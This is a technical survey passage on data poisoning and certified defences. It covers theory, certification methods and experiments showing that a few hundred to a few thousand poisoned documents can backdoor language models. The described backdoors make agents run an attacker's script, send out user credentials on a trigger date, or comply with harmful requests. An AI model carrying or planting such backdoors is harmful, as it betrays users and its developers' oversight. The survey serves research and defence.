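The near-tie in the coin example is an example of concentration of measure. If a dataset's n records are independent and a property of the dataset has a reasonable chance of occurring, then almost every dataset is within about √n record changes of having it.

For example, 10,000 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 5,100 heads about 2 per cent of the time. But they produce at least 4,850 heads 99.9 per cent of the time, so an adversary who can change 250 tosses, or 2.5 per cent of them, can almost always reach 5,100. For an equally unlikely result in a million tosses, the adversary needs to change 2,500, or only 0.25 per cent.

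Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied this fact to training data. Suppose a learner has a small probability of getting a chosen input wrong because it drew an unlucky training set. They proved that an adversary can raise this probability to nearly 1 by replacing about √n records, up to logarithmic factors. Every replacement has the correct label, so checking labels would not expose the attack.

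The theorem has several conditions, and some are demanding:

- **Independent records.** If every record were a copy of one coin toss, turning a sample of all heads into a majority of tails would take about n/2 changes. Web pages often copy one another, so a crawl does not fully satisfy this condition.
- **A reasonable starting probability.** It must be at least 1 divided by some power of n. With a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, reversing the majority in 10,000 tosses takes about 4,000 changes. The theorem therefore gives no cheap attack on an input that the learner almost never gets wrong.
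- **A deterministic learner.** The argument can also cover randomised learners, but the property must then concern the distribution of trained models. An adversary might make a wrong answer slightly more likely than a right one, for instance, without making it certain.
- **Full access to the data.** The adversary sees the whole training set and can replace any record. In earlier attacks that Mahloujifar and colleagues describe, the adversary controlled a share p of the records and did not know the later ones. Those attacks raised the error only by an amount of order p.

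Limited computing power is less of an obstacle for attackers. The original theorem shows that suitable changes exist, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time methods for finding them.

The theorem is consistent with the rate dη, which is an average over test points. Replacing √n records makes η = 1/√n, so when a perfect hypothesis exists, the average error should be about d/√n, which approaches zero as n grows. The concentration attack works on inputs that the learner already had some chance of getting wrong, and with enough clean data there are few of them.

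### Spare capacity and backdoors

A model's accuracy on clean data does not limit its errors on other inputs. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can be 100 per cent accurate and still be wrong on inputs that have zero probability. A backdoor exploits such inputs, because its trigger never appears in clean data.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures a hypothesis class's vulnerability to backdoors by its memorisation capacity, which is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs the class can label in any way while still labelling clean data correctly. This number lies between zero and the VC dimension. If the learner picks any hypothesis with no training errors, and triggers leave an input's true label unchanged, a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity for inputs with triggers is at least one. A capacity of k allows k backdoors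 at once.

The unused feature t in the ridge regression example is an example of spare capacity. A linear classifier with p features has capacity at least p − s when the clean data vary in only s dimensions. If the data fill a solid convex region and the boundary must pass through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any tilt of the boundary mislabels some clean inputs. Other classifiers can have positive capacity even when the data fill the whole space. For example, a classifier on a line that is allowed more sign changes than the true rule needs can use the extra ones to make exceptions at isolated points.

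The number of poison records that suffices for a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can be tiny. This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, because their adversary must outweigh the clean records of x₂, which increase with the size of the dataset, whereas no clean records contradict a backdoor's poison.

A more cautious learner can sometimes detect the attack. Suppose the learner requires every training record to lie as far from the boundary as the clean data allow, and the trigger moves an input by no more than that distance. Manoj and Blum proved that with enough poisoned data, no linear classifier can then fit all the data, which reveals the tampering.

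### The lethal-dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit that depends on n, the number of clean records the best learner needs to get a particular input right, rather than on VC dimension. Under their conjecture, no learner with N training records can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If n is 500, the lethal dose for a dataset of 50,000 would be around 100 poisoned records, or an average of one in every random sample of 500.

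The rate dη fits this pattern. When a perfect hypothesis exists, reaching error ε takes about d/ε clean records, and poisoning a fraction η = ε/d of the data can force an error of about ε.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for two simple tasks. In one, each of m equally common inputs has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. The learner needs about m records to see a given input, and the adversary needs to alter only the 1/m of the data that contains it. In the other task, the learner matches groups of inputs to class names.

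They also prove a lower bound on n for classes with normally distributed features. The conjecture requires an upper bound, because a larger n would make the predicted dose smaller than the dose they proved sufficient.

A biased coin shows that this gap matters. If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, about 2,500 tosses give the right majority 84 per cent of the time. The predicted dose for a million tosses is about 400, but reversing the majority takes about 10,000 changes, 25 times as many. For a coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time, the predicted dose is 4, but the attack takes about 1,000 changes, 250 times as many. The ratio grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no single constant makes the conjecture true for all such coins. The conjecture still has no general proof, and it appears to fail for noisy labels if the constant must be the same for every task.

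It is also a poor guide to indiscriminate poisoning. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that poisoned data that makes a learner misclassify one test input may have no effect on another, so adding up the errors from separate attacks overestimates how many a single poisoned set can cause.

### Large networks

The VC dimension of a neural network with ReLU activations grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters. If d equals ResNet-18's parameter count of about 11 million, altering one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives dη ≈ 220, so the upper bound guarantees nothing. Without any poison, the corresponding bound on error, of order d/n, is also about 220. Such networks still classify new images accurately, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a network is fragile.

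The lower bounds are hard to apply for a different reason. They prove that some distribution is hard to learn from poisoned data, but the distribution of real photographs may be very different from that one.

For backdoors, by contrast, the theory overestimates how much poisoned data an attack needs. Manoj and Blum's sufficient number of poison records grows with d, so it would be in the billions for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 documents can be enough.

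Kearns and Li's bound does not involve d, so the size of a network doesn't weaken it. The bound applies only when the learner cannot rule out either hypothesis in advance, so a developer who knows from another source how to label x₂ can ignore the poisoned data.

The rate dη is more informative when a developer keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a final layer. With 512 features and two classes, that layer is a linear classifier with d = 513, and one altered record in 50,000 gives dη ≈ 0.01. This calculation covers only poison in the final layer's training data, so it doesn't rule out harm from a pretrained network that was already poisoned.

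## Proving that a training run withstands a given amount of poison

The limits for all learners describe the worst data distribution, or an average over test points. A bank that has just trained a loan model needs to know something more specific: whether poison in its own data could have changed the decision on one particular applicant. A certificate is a proof that it could not. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, write the statement to be proved as

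P(M(D̃)) is true for every D̃ in 𝒯(D)

D is the training set the bank holds, M its training procedure, 𝒯(D) the set of all datasets that differ from D by no more than the budget, and P a property of the trained model, such as refusing this applicant. The certificate covers this dataset, this procedure and this input. It is still useful if D already contains poison. If the attack can be undone within the budget, the clean dataset is in 𝒯(D), so training on it would have led to the same decision.

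A certification method is sound if every statement it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true statement. A method that never certifies anything is sound, so soundness alone does not make a method useful. If a sound but incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may still be safe.

### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) derives certificates from a vote among models trained on separate groups of records, the same kind of vote that Hanneke and colleagues' learner uses.

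1. Compute a hash of each record, which is a number that depends on that record alone. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the record's part.
3. Train one model on each part, with the records in sorted order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
4. Answer with the class that gets the most votes, and break ties in favour of the class with the lower number.

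An added record goes into one part and leaves the others unchanged, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models give 620 votes to "cat", 300 to "dog" and 80 to other classes. Each vote that the attacker moves from cat to dog narrows the lead of 320 by two, so 160 added records could tie the count at 460 each. The certificate therefore covers 160 added records if ties go to cat, and 159 if they go to dog. Deleting a record also counts as one change, but altering a record counts as two, because its new hash may move it to a different part, so the certificate covers only about 80 altered records.

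The proof makes no assumption about the type of network or whether training converges. The table shows what Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images, counting an image only if the vote also classified it correctly. Training times are for one graphics processor and equal the time per part multiplied by the number of parts.

| Data | Parts | Certified additions or deletions | Accuracy without an attack | Training time |
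|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 5 hours |
| GTSRB (39,209 traffic signs) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 2.7 hours |

A certificate can never exceed k/2, half the number of parts, so certifying against more poison means splitting the training data into more parts, which leaves each model with less data. Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on about 20 images each are right half the time, and their combined vote is right 93 per cent of the time. On photographs, adding parts lowers accuracy so much that the certificates shrink.

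The results are much better if the attacker can only change labels. All the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images, and a flipped label affects only the model trained on the part that contains it. Levine and Feizi split the CIFAR-10 training set into 1,000 parts and certified half the test images against 392 flips, at 89 per cent accuracy.

Later work relaxes parts of the design. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains stronger certificates than separate parts provide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, where records depend on one another. It assigns each link to a part using the features of the two nodes it joins, so altering one link still affects only one part.

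The vote count also assumes that a single record can change any model's answer, which is usually far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many label flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would change the vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original winner. The attacker has to change four votes, so the ordinary certificate is for three flips. If changing any one model's answer takes at least 30 flips, the attack needs at least 120 and the certificate rises to at least 119. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained on ten parts and analysed this way tolerated up to 26.5 per cent more flips for the median test image than one trained on 1,000 parts.

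### Bounding every reachable parameter

Abstract Gradient Training certifies a single model. It computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed attack, and updates these intervals at every training step. An arbitrary record could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so when the attacker can replace records, the training procedure must clip each entry of every record's gradient to lie between −κ and κ. With n replaced records in a batch of b, the average gradient then lies between

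(sum of the b − n smallest lower bounds − nκ)/b and (sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ)/b

Suppose a model predicts θx with loss (θx − y)², starting at θ = 0. A batch has four records, all with x = 1, and y equal to 1, 1, 2 and 2, so their gradients are −2, −2, −4 and −4. The attacker can replace one record, and κ = 5. The lowest possible gradient sum, −15, comes from replacing a gradient of −2 with −5. The highest, −3, comes from replacing a gradient of −4 with 5. The average is therefore between −3.75 and −0.75, and a step with learning rate 0.1 takes θ to between 0.075 and 0.375, compared with 0.3 on clean data.

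In the next step on the same batch, each clean gradient is also an interval because θ is uncertain. The same calculation puts θ between 0.094 and 0.739, so the interval's width grows from 0.3 to 0.645. An attacker could actually reach only values from 0.139 to 0.694. The computed interval is wider because the method combines the highest θ with the lowest gradient, although that gradient occurs only when θ is low. In a network with many parameters, the method also treats the attacker as able to choose the worst records separately for each parameter.

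These errors accumulate, so useful certificates tend to need large batches or few passes through the data. The calculation itself is cheap, and typically less than doubles the training time. Sosnin and colleagues tested it in several settings:

- **Household electricity use.** For a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, they obtained an informative bound on the error even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records in a batch.
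- **Retinal scans.** They fine-tuned the last layer of a small convolutional network on images of an additional eye disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 of the 6,000 labels in a batch could be wrong.
- **Handwritten digits.** They certified a classifier against label flips in a few seconds, after reducing each MNIST image to 32 features. They put the time for partition and vote with 3,000 models at about 20 hours, but it gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested.

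The budget applies to each batch, and an attacker could put all the poison in one batch, so a budget of n guarantees protection against only n poisoned records in the whole dataset. The certificates also assume fixed starting parameters, data order and training settings. In the retinal experiment, they don't cover poison in the data used to train the original model.

Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on 128 artificial records, using a model with ten parameters and an attacker who could flip one label. The interval widths totaled 339.7 after 2.2 seconds of computation, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3.

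### Exact certification

That exact calculation bounded each parameter separately. In 2026 work on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues instead put the attack, the training run and the test into one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters record i and 0 otherwise, and the constraint Σsᵢ ≤ n limits the attacker to altering n records. Other variables represent the altered records, the parameters after every training step and the final model's answers.

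The solver computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst case. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a working attack, so it gives a lower bound. Relaxing the constraints, for example by letting sᵢ be a fraction, gives an upper bound that no attack can exceed. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has found the best possible attack, and the method is complete as well as sound. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

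All the experiments used a single linear layer, with one hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

| Data | Training records | Attack solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | Replacing 8 records with any others |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | Shifting 50 outcomes by up to 0.5 |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 100 | Flipping up to 5 labels |

The diabetes attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On the half-moons data, the solver could not finish within an hour once the attacker had six flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five records out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Earlier incomplete methods could not guarantee an accuracy above zero in any of these experiments, because they need much larger datasets.

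### Robustness is NP-complete even for linear classifiers

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who flips training labels to change the answer on one test input. They define robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input the attacker's label. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that computes it exactly in every case.

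The proof converts a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover is the task of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point i becomes a record with a 1 in feature i and a negative label. Each link between points i and j becomes a record with a 1 in features i and j and in one extra feature, and a positive label. The test input has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative. The extra feature must then have a negative weight, so a link's record can stay positive only if i or j has a positive weight, which requires flipping that point's label. The smallest successful attack therefore flips the labels of a smallest set of points that touches every link.

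The printed proof has a gap, because it allows classifiers with a constant term. A classifier that outputs "positive" whenever at least two features equal 1 then fits all the labels and achieves the attacker's goal with no flips. Adding enough copies of an all-zero record with a positive label rules this out, so the theorem still holds.

Gupta and colleagues also computed practical bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data, solved each part exactly and added the results. For the upper bound, they trained a classifier on the data plus many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, then counted the original labels it got wrong. On 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 records, the lower bound took under four minutes per test input on average and the upper bound under two. The two bounds were far apart. They averaged 87 and 2,542 label flips on the largest dataset, Census Income,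 and 0.03 and 10.8 for 1,404 handwritten digits. In one case, relabelling two training images was enough to make a classifier misclassify a 0 as a 4.

These bounds concern whether a suitable classifier exists, not whether training would find it, so they don't certify a trained model. Flipping the labels that gave the upper bound on Census Income produced the desired answer only about a third of the time. The lower bound can also mislead if no linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly. Robustness then counts labels that any linear classifier would get wrong anyway, and a trained model might change its answer after far fewer flips.

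### What this means for large models

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases of an exact problem, so one can still compute a sound but loose bound, and partition and vote needs only a count of the votes once the models are trained. A small change to the problem can also make it easy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found an exact polynomial-time certificate against label flips for infinitely wide networks, where an earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred records. With a regression loss, the network's output is a fixed weighted sum of the training labels. With two classes, the attacker's best choice is to flip the labels that move the sum furthest, which can be found by sorting. For a network of finite width, this certificate is only an approximation.

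Lower accuracy and slower answers are a more immediate obstacle for large models. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested partition and vote on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Accuracy fell from 52.5 per cent with one model to 35.9 with three parts and 18.3 with 16, although 16 parts can certify at most eight added records. Training took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3 because they used narrower networks for the smaller parts, but answering took nearly six times as long. They suggest limiting the number of parts to about N/n, the dataset's size divided by the number of records a learner needs, as in the lethal-dose conjecture. If the conjecture holds, no defence can do much better than partition and vote with the most data-efficient learner.

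A defence can withstand more poison than its certificate guarantees. With 32 poisoned images, a large-patch backdoor succeeded 70 per cent of the time against a single model, but 23 per cent of the time when the training data was split into 16 parts. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded about 97 per cent of the time even with the data split into 16 parts.

Language models raise a further difficulty because each token depends on the ones before it. If poison changes an early token, the certificates for later tokens no longer apply. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models give three tokens 50, 30 and 10 votes, and ties go against the attacker. Changing the winner takes 11 poisoned records,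 but making the third token win takes 21. Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an agent's tool calls when an attacker could modify up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens.

The certificates cover data used after pre-training, and slow answers remain an unsolved problem. Applying the method to pre-training would take far more computation. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens into 1,000 parts would leave 5.9 billion for each model, and every answer would require running all 1,000 models to certify it against at most 500 added documents.

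The developer also has to choose the level of protection before knowing how much poison there is. In partition and vote, the number of parts sets the maximum budget and accounts for much of the accuracy loss, although the developer can read each input's certificate from the votes afterwards. In Abstract Gradient Training, the bounds on every update depend on the budget n, so certifying a larger budget means recomputing the bounds for the whole run.

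## Whether a fraction or a fixed number of documents poisons a language model

A developer choosing a budget for a certificate needs to know whether an attacker must use more poison as the training data grows. In most of the theory, the budget is a fraction of the data, which suggests that a corpus a hundred times larger takes a hundred times as much poison. Early experiments on language models also used fractions. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of a pre-training corpus and trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

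Developers normally train larger models on more text, so poisoning a fixed percentage of a large model's training data requires a very large number of documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts Wikipedia at 0.067 per cent of the documents in a modern corpus. To supply 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have to plant more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

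### 250 documents

Davies and Gal, with Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each setup with three random seeds.

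The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Its effect was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents.

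The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is, and how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1 per cent.

| Training data | Tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
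| Olmo 3, for comparison | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |

Davies and Gal did not test any model as large as Olmo 3. In their comparison of all four model sizes, larger models were also trained on more data. The larger models may have needed fewer examples to learn, which would have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range of data size.

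Their fine-tuning experiments hold the model fixed and vary the dataset size over a wider range. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Reaching 80 per cent success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. By the curve they fitted to those results, 80 per cent success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000, though they warn that many other formulas would fit equally well.

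The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the German experiment, cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Concentrating the poisoned examples in a few batches also made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps to learn the behaviour.

### A backdoor that survives clean training

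A developer normally fine-tunes a pre-trained model before releasing it, and in Davies and Gal's tests fine-tuning largely removed the backdoor. They fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 such examples, and almost to zero for Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

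Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data, using example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, to produce an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agents download and run a script from the attacker's server.

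One trigger was a rare string in material the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives success rates after all the fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | File path: at least one success in 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
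|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues' main measure is Pass@32. They run the agent 32 times on each prompt and count the prompt as a success if any attempt contains the malicious command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who encounters the trigger once, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate, which is about one in two for the largest model and the file-path trigger.

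Pass@32 also can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate, because prompts differ in vulnerability. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 3.96 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 73 per cent of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20 per cent did.

Fine-tuning barely weakened the file-path backdoor. Pass@32 for the largest model was 92.0 per cent after the first clean stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. The difference from Davies and Gal's result may come from the fine-tuning data. Davies and Gal used German questions with English answers, which directly contradicted the behaviour they had planted, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the link between trigger and command. Hu and colleagues' test is closer to practice, because a developer who doesn't know what a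 backdoor does can't train directly against it.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on matching tasks. They did about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

### Does size make a model more vulnerable?

All three models were trained on the same data and the same poison, so dilution does not explain why success rose with model size. Success also varied a great deal between training runs. With the file-path trigger, the middle model's Pass@32 ranged from 24 to 84 per cent across three seeds. The poison's form mattered even more. The figures above are for the more effective of two kinds of document, and the other kind reached only 3.2 per cent on the largest model.

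*ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent trend between model size and backdoor success across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. One that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion but was largely ineffective on Llama-3.1-8B. Larger size may therefore help an attacker within one model family and training recipe but not reliably predict whether a backdoor will work across families.

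### Less poison for the agent

Hu and colleagues' 0.1 per cent amounted to about 500,000 short documents. They also tried smaller amounts, with one training run per setting. The attack's success rate was zero in all five runs with 250 documents, including one with the largest model and the file-path trigger.

With 2,500 documents, the largest model still responded to the rare string on 1.4 per cent of prompts by Pass@32. The single-attempt rate was 0.07 per cent, or about one attempt in 1,400. The paper's abstract mentions the 1.4 per cent result just after the 92 per cent figure, which is for the file path.

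The runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string fit neither a simple rule based on count nor one based on fraction.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned fraction | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results would be similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and the smallest model would be the most vulnerable if only their fraction of the training data mattered. Differences in model size or chance could explain part of the pattern.

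It is also uncertain whether to count poisoned documents or tokens. Hu and colleagues' documents average about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Davies and Gal's, so 250 of them contain only an eighth as much text. But even 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' documents, or about 500,000 tokens, had almost no effect, while 420,000 tokens of Davies and Gal's reliably produced gibberish. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not carry over to Hu and colleagues' backdoor in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

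### Replications and contrary results

In *SilentCall*, the most direct replication, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. It never met this threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but commonly did from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples did not predict whether the backdoor was installed, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

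The proportion of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Besides enough poison to install the behaviour, an attacker needs enough clean data to confine it to the trigger.

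*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The attack was about equally successful across training sets of different sizes when the amount of poisoned data was constant.

Other experiments show that the number of poisoned examples only partly explains whether an attack succeeds. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tuned small add-on sets of weights and found that average success rose from 31 per cent with 15 poisoned examples to over 90 per cent by 24. Between those counts, success depended heavily on which examples the researchers had drawn. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), Muhamed, Diab and colleagues held the model, clean data and number of poisoned examples fixed, and success still ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on the examples chosen. A threshold measured with random examples can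 therefore overstate how many a careful attacker needs.

The clearest evidence against a fixed number comes from research on memorisation, where the fraction clearly matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, artificial biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some of them up to 256 times. With the number of repetitions fixed, an 8-billion-parameter model remembered the text less well after training on the larger corpus. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end.

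### Why the number might stay constant

Theories that describe a trained model as the minimum of its average loss can't predict that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough at every dataset size, because that average depends only on the proportions of the data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a small model of this kind exactly. When the poisoned fraction falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times stronger for a classifier with fixed features, but only about three times stronger for one that learns its own. Small fractions are therefore more dangerous than linear models suggest. The trigger must still get stronger as the fraction falls, so the result explains only part of what Davies and Gal observed.

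Real training is a finite series of steps, and the number of poisoned steps can matter if little happens between them to undo their effect. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the response to a trigger by one unit, and each clean document weakens it by a small proportion c. After N documents with k poisoned ones spread evenly among them, the response is about

k(1 − e^(−cN)) / (cN)

When cN is far below 1, the response is close to k, so it depends on the number of poisoned documents. When cN is far above 1, the response is close to k/(cN), which is proportional to the poisoned fraction. For example, if k = 250 and the data grows from one million to 20 million documents, the response falls only from 250 to 248 when c is one in a billion, but from 158 to 12.5 when c is one in a million.

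A rare trigger would keep c small, because few clean documents contain it and so few gradients counteract the poison. Davies and Gal found that further clean pre-training weakened the German backdoor only slowly, which is consistent with a small c. But the artificial people in Wei and colleagues' biographies should also be rare in clean text, and models still memorized them less well when the corpus was larger. In Hu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary-looking path also worked far better as a trigger than a rare string, although the two were tested on different kinds of request. A cleaner test would add the trigger to varying numbers of harmless documents and measure whether the attack then needs more poison.

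Larger models may learn from fewer examples. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed artificial biographies with web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30 per cent of the data, but it memorised 80 per cent of the facts in them when they made up 40 per cent. A model with 70 million parameters still failed to memorise the biographies when they made up 20 per cent of the data, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. They argue that a model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers its loss most, so it doesn't store facts that make up less than a critical fraction of the data.

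That account uses fractions, but it can also be consistent with a constant number of documents. Suppose the loss on web text is a constant plus a term proportional to M^(−α), where M is model size. One more unit of capacity for web text then lowers the loss by an amount proportional to M^(−α−1), and the critical fraction shrinks at the same rate. If data grow in proportion to M, the fraction made up by a fixed number of documents shrinks more slowly, as 1/M. The number of documents needed would then fall slightly as models grow.

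For a model of fixed size, however, the same theory predicts that the number of poisoned documents needed rises with the amount of training data. Davies and Gal saw almost no rise in fine-tuning over a hundredfold range of data, but pre-training may differ. Pre-training models of one size on widely different amounts of data, with the same poison, would settle this.

**The behaviour may be unusually simple.** To produce gibberish, a model needs to learn only one rule, which lowers the loss on hundreds of tokens in every poisoned document. Gu and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to store several facts about each of hundreds of thousands of people. Anthropic's summary of the work with Davies and Gal limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The 750 examples in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments and the failure of 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues'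 suggest that harder behaviours need more poison, but those experiments also used different models, triggers and learning rates. To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers would have to teach one model several behaviours of increasing difficulty and hold everything else fixed.

### What remains of the theory

Poisoning a model with a fixed number of documents is consistent with the limits stated as fractions of the training data. Kearns and Li's bound covers only inputs that occur in clean data, and Manoj and Blum's theorem on backdoors already allowed for a fixed number of poison records. The lethal-dose conjecture limits how much poison the best possible learner can tolerate, but ordinary training may fail with much less.

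The poisoned fraction also remains the natural measure of damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models similar to Olmo on corpora with different shares of corrupted text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In this setting, all the clean data also shape the predictions that the corrupted text affects, so adding clean data reduces the damage.

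Certificates based on partition and vote are stated as a number of records, so they apply directly to a fixed number of documents. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 added documents would require at least 500 parts. If Olmo 3's pre-training data were split into 500 parts, each would be about as large as the corpus for Davies and Gal's smallest model.

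## How privacy, poisoning and leakage are connected

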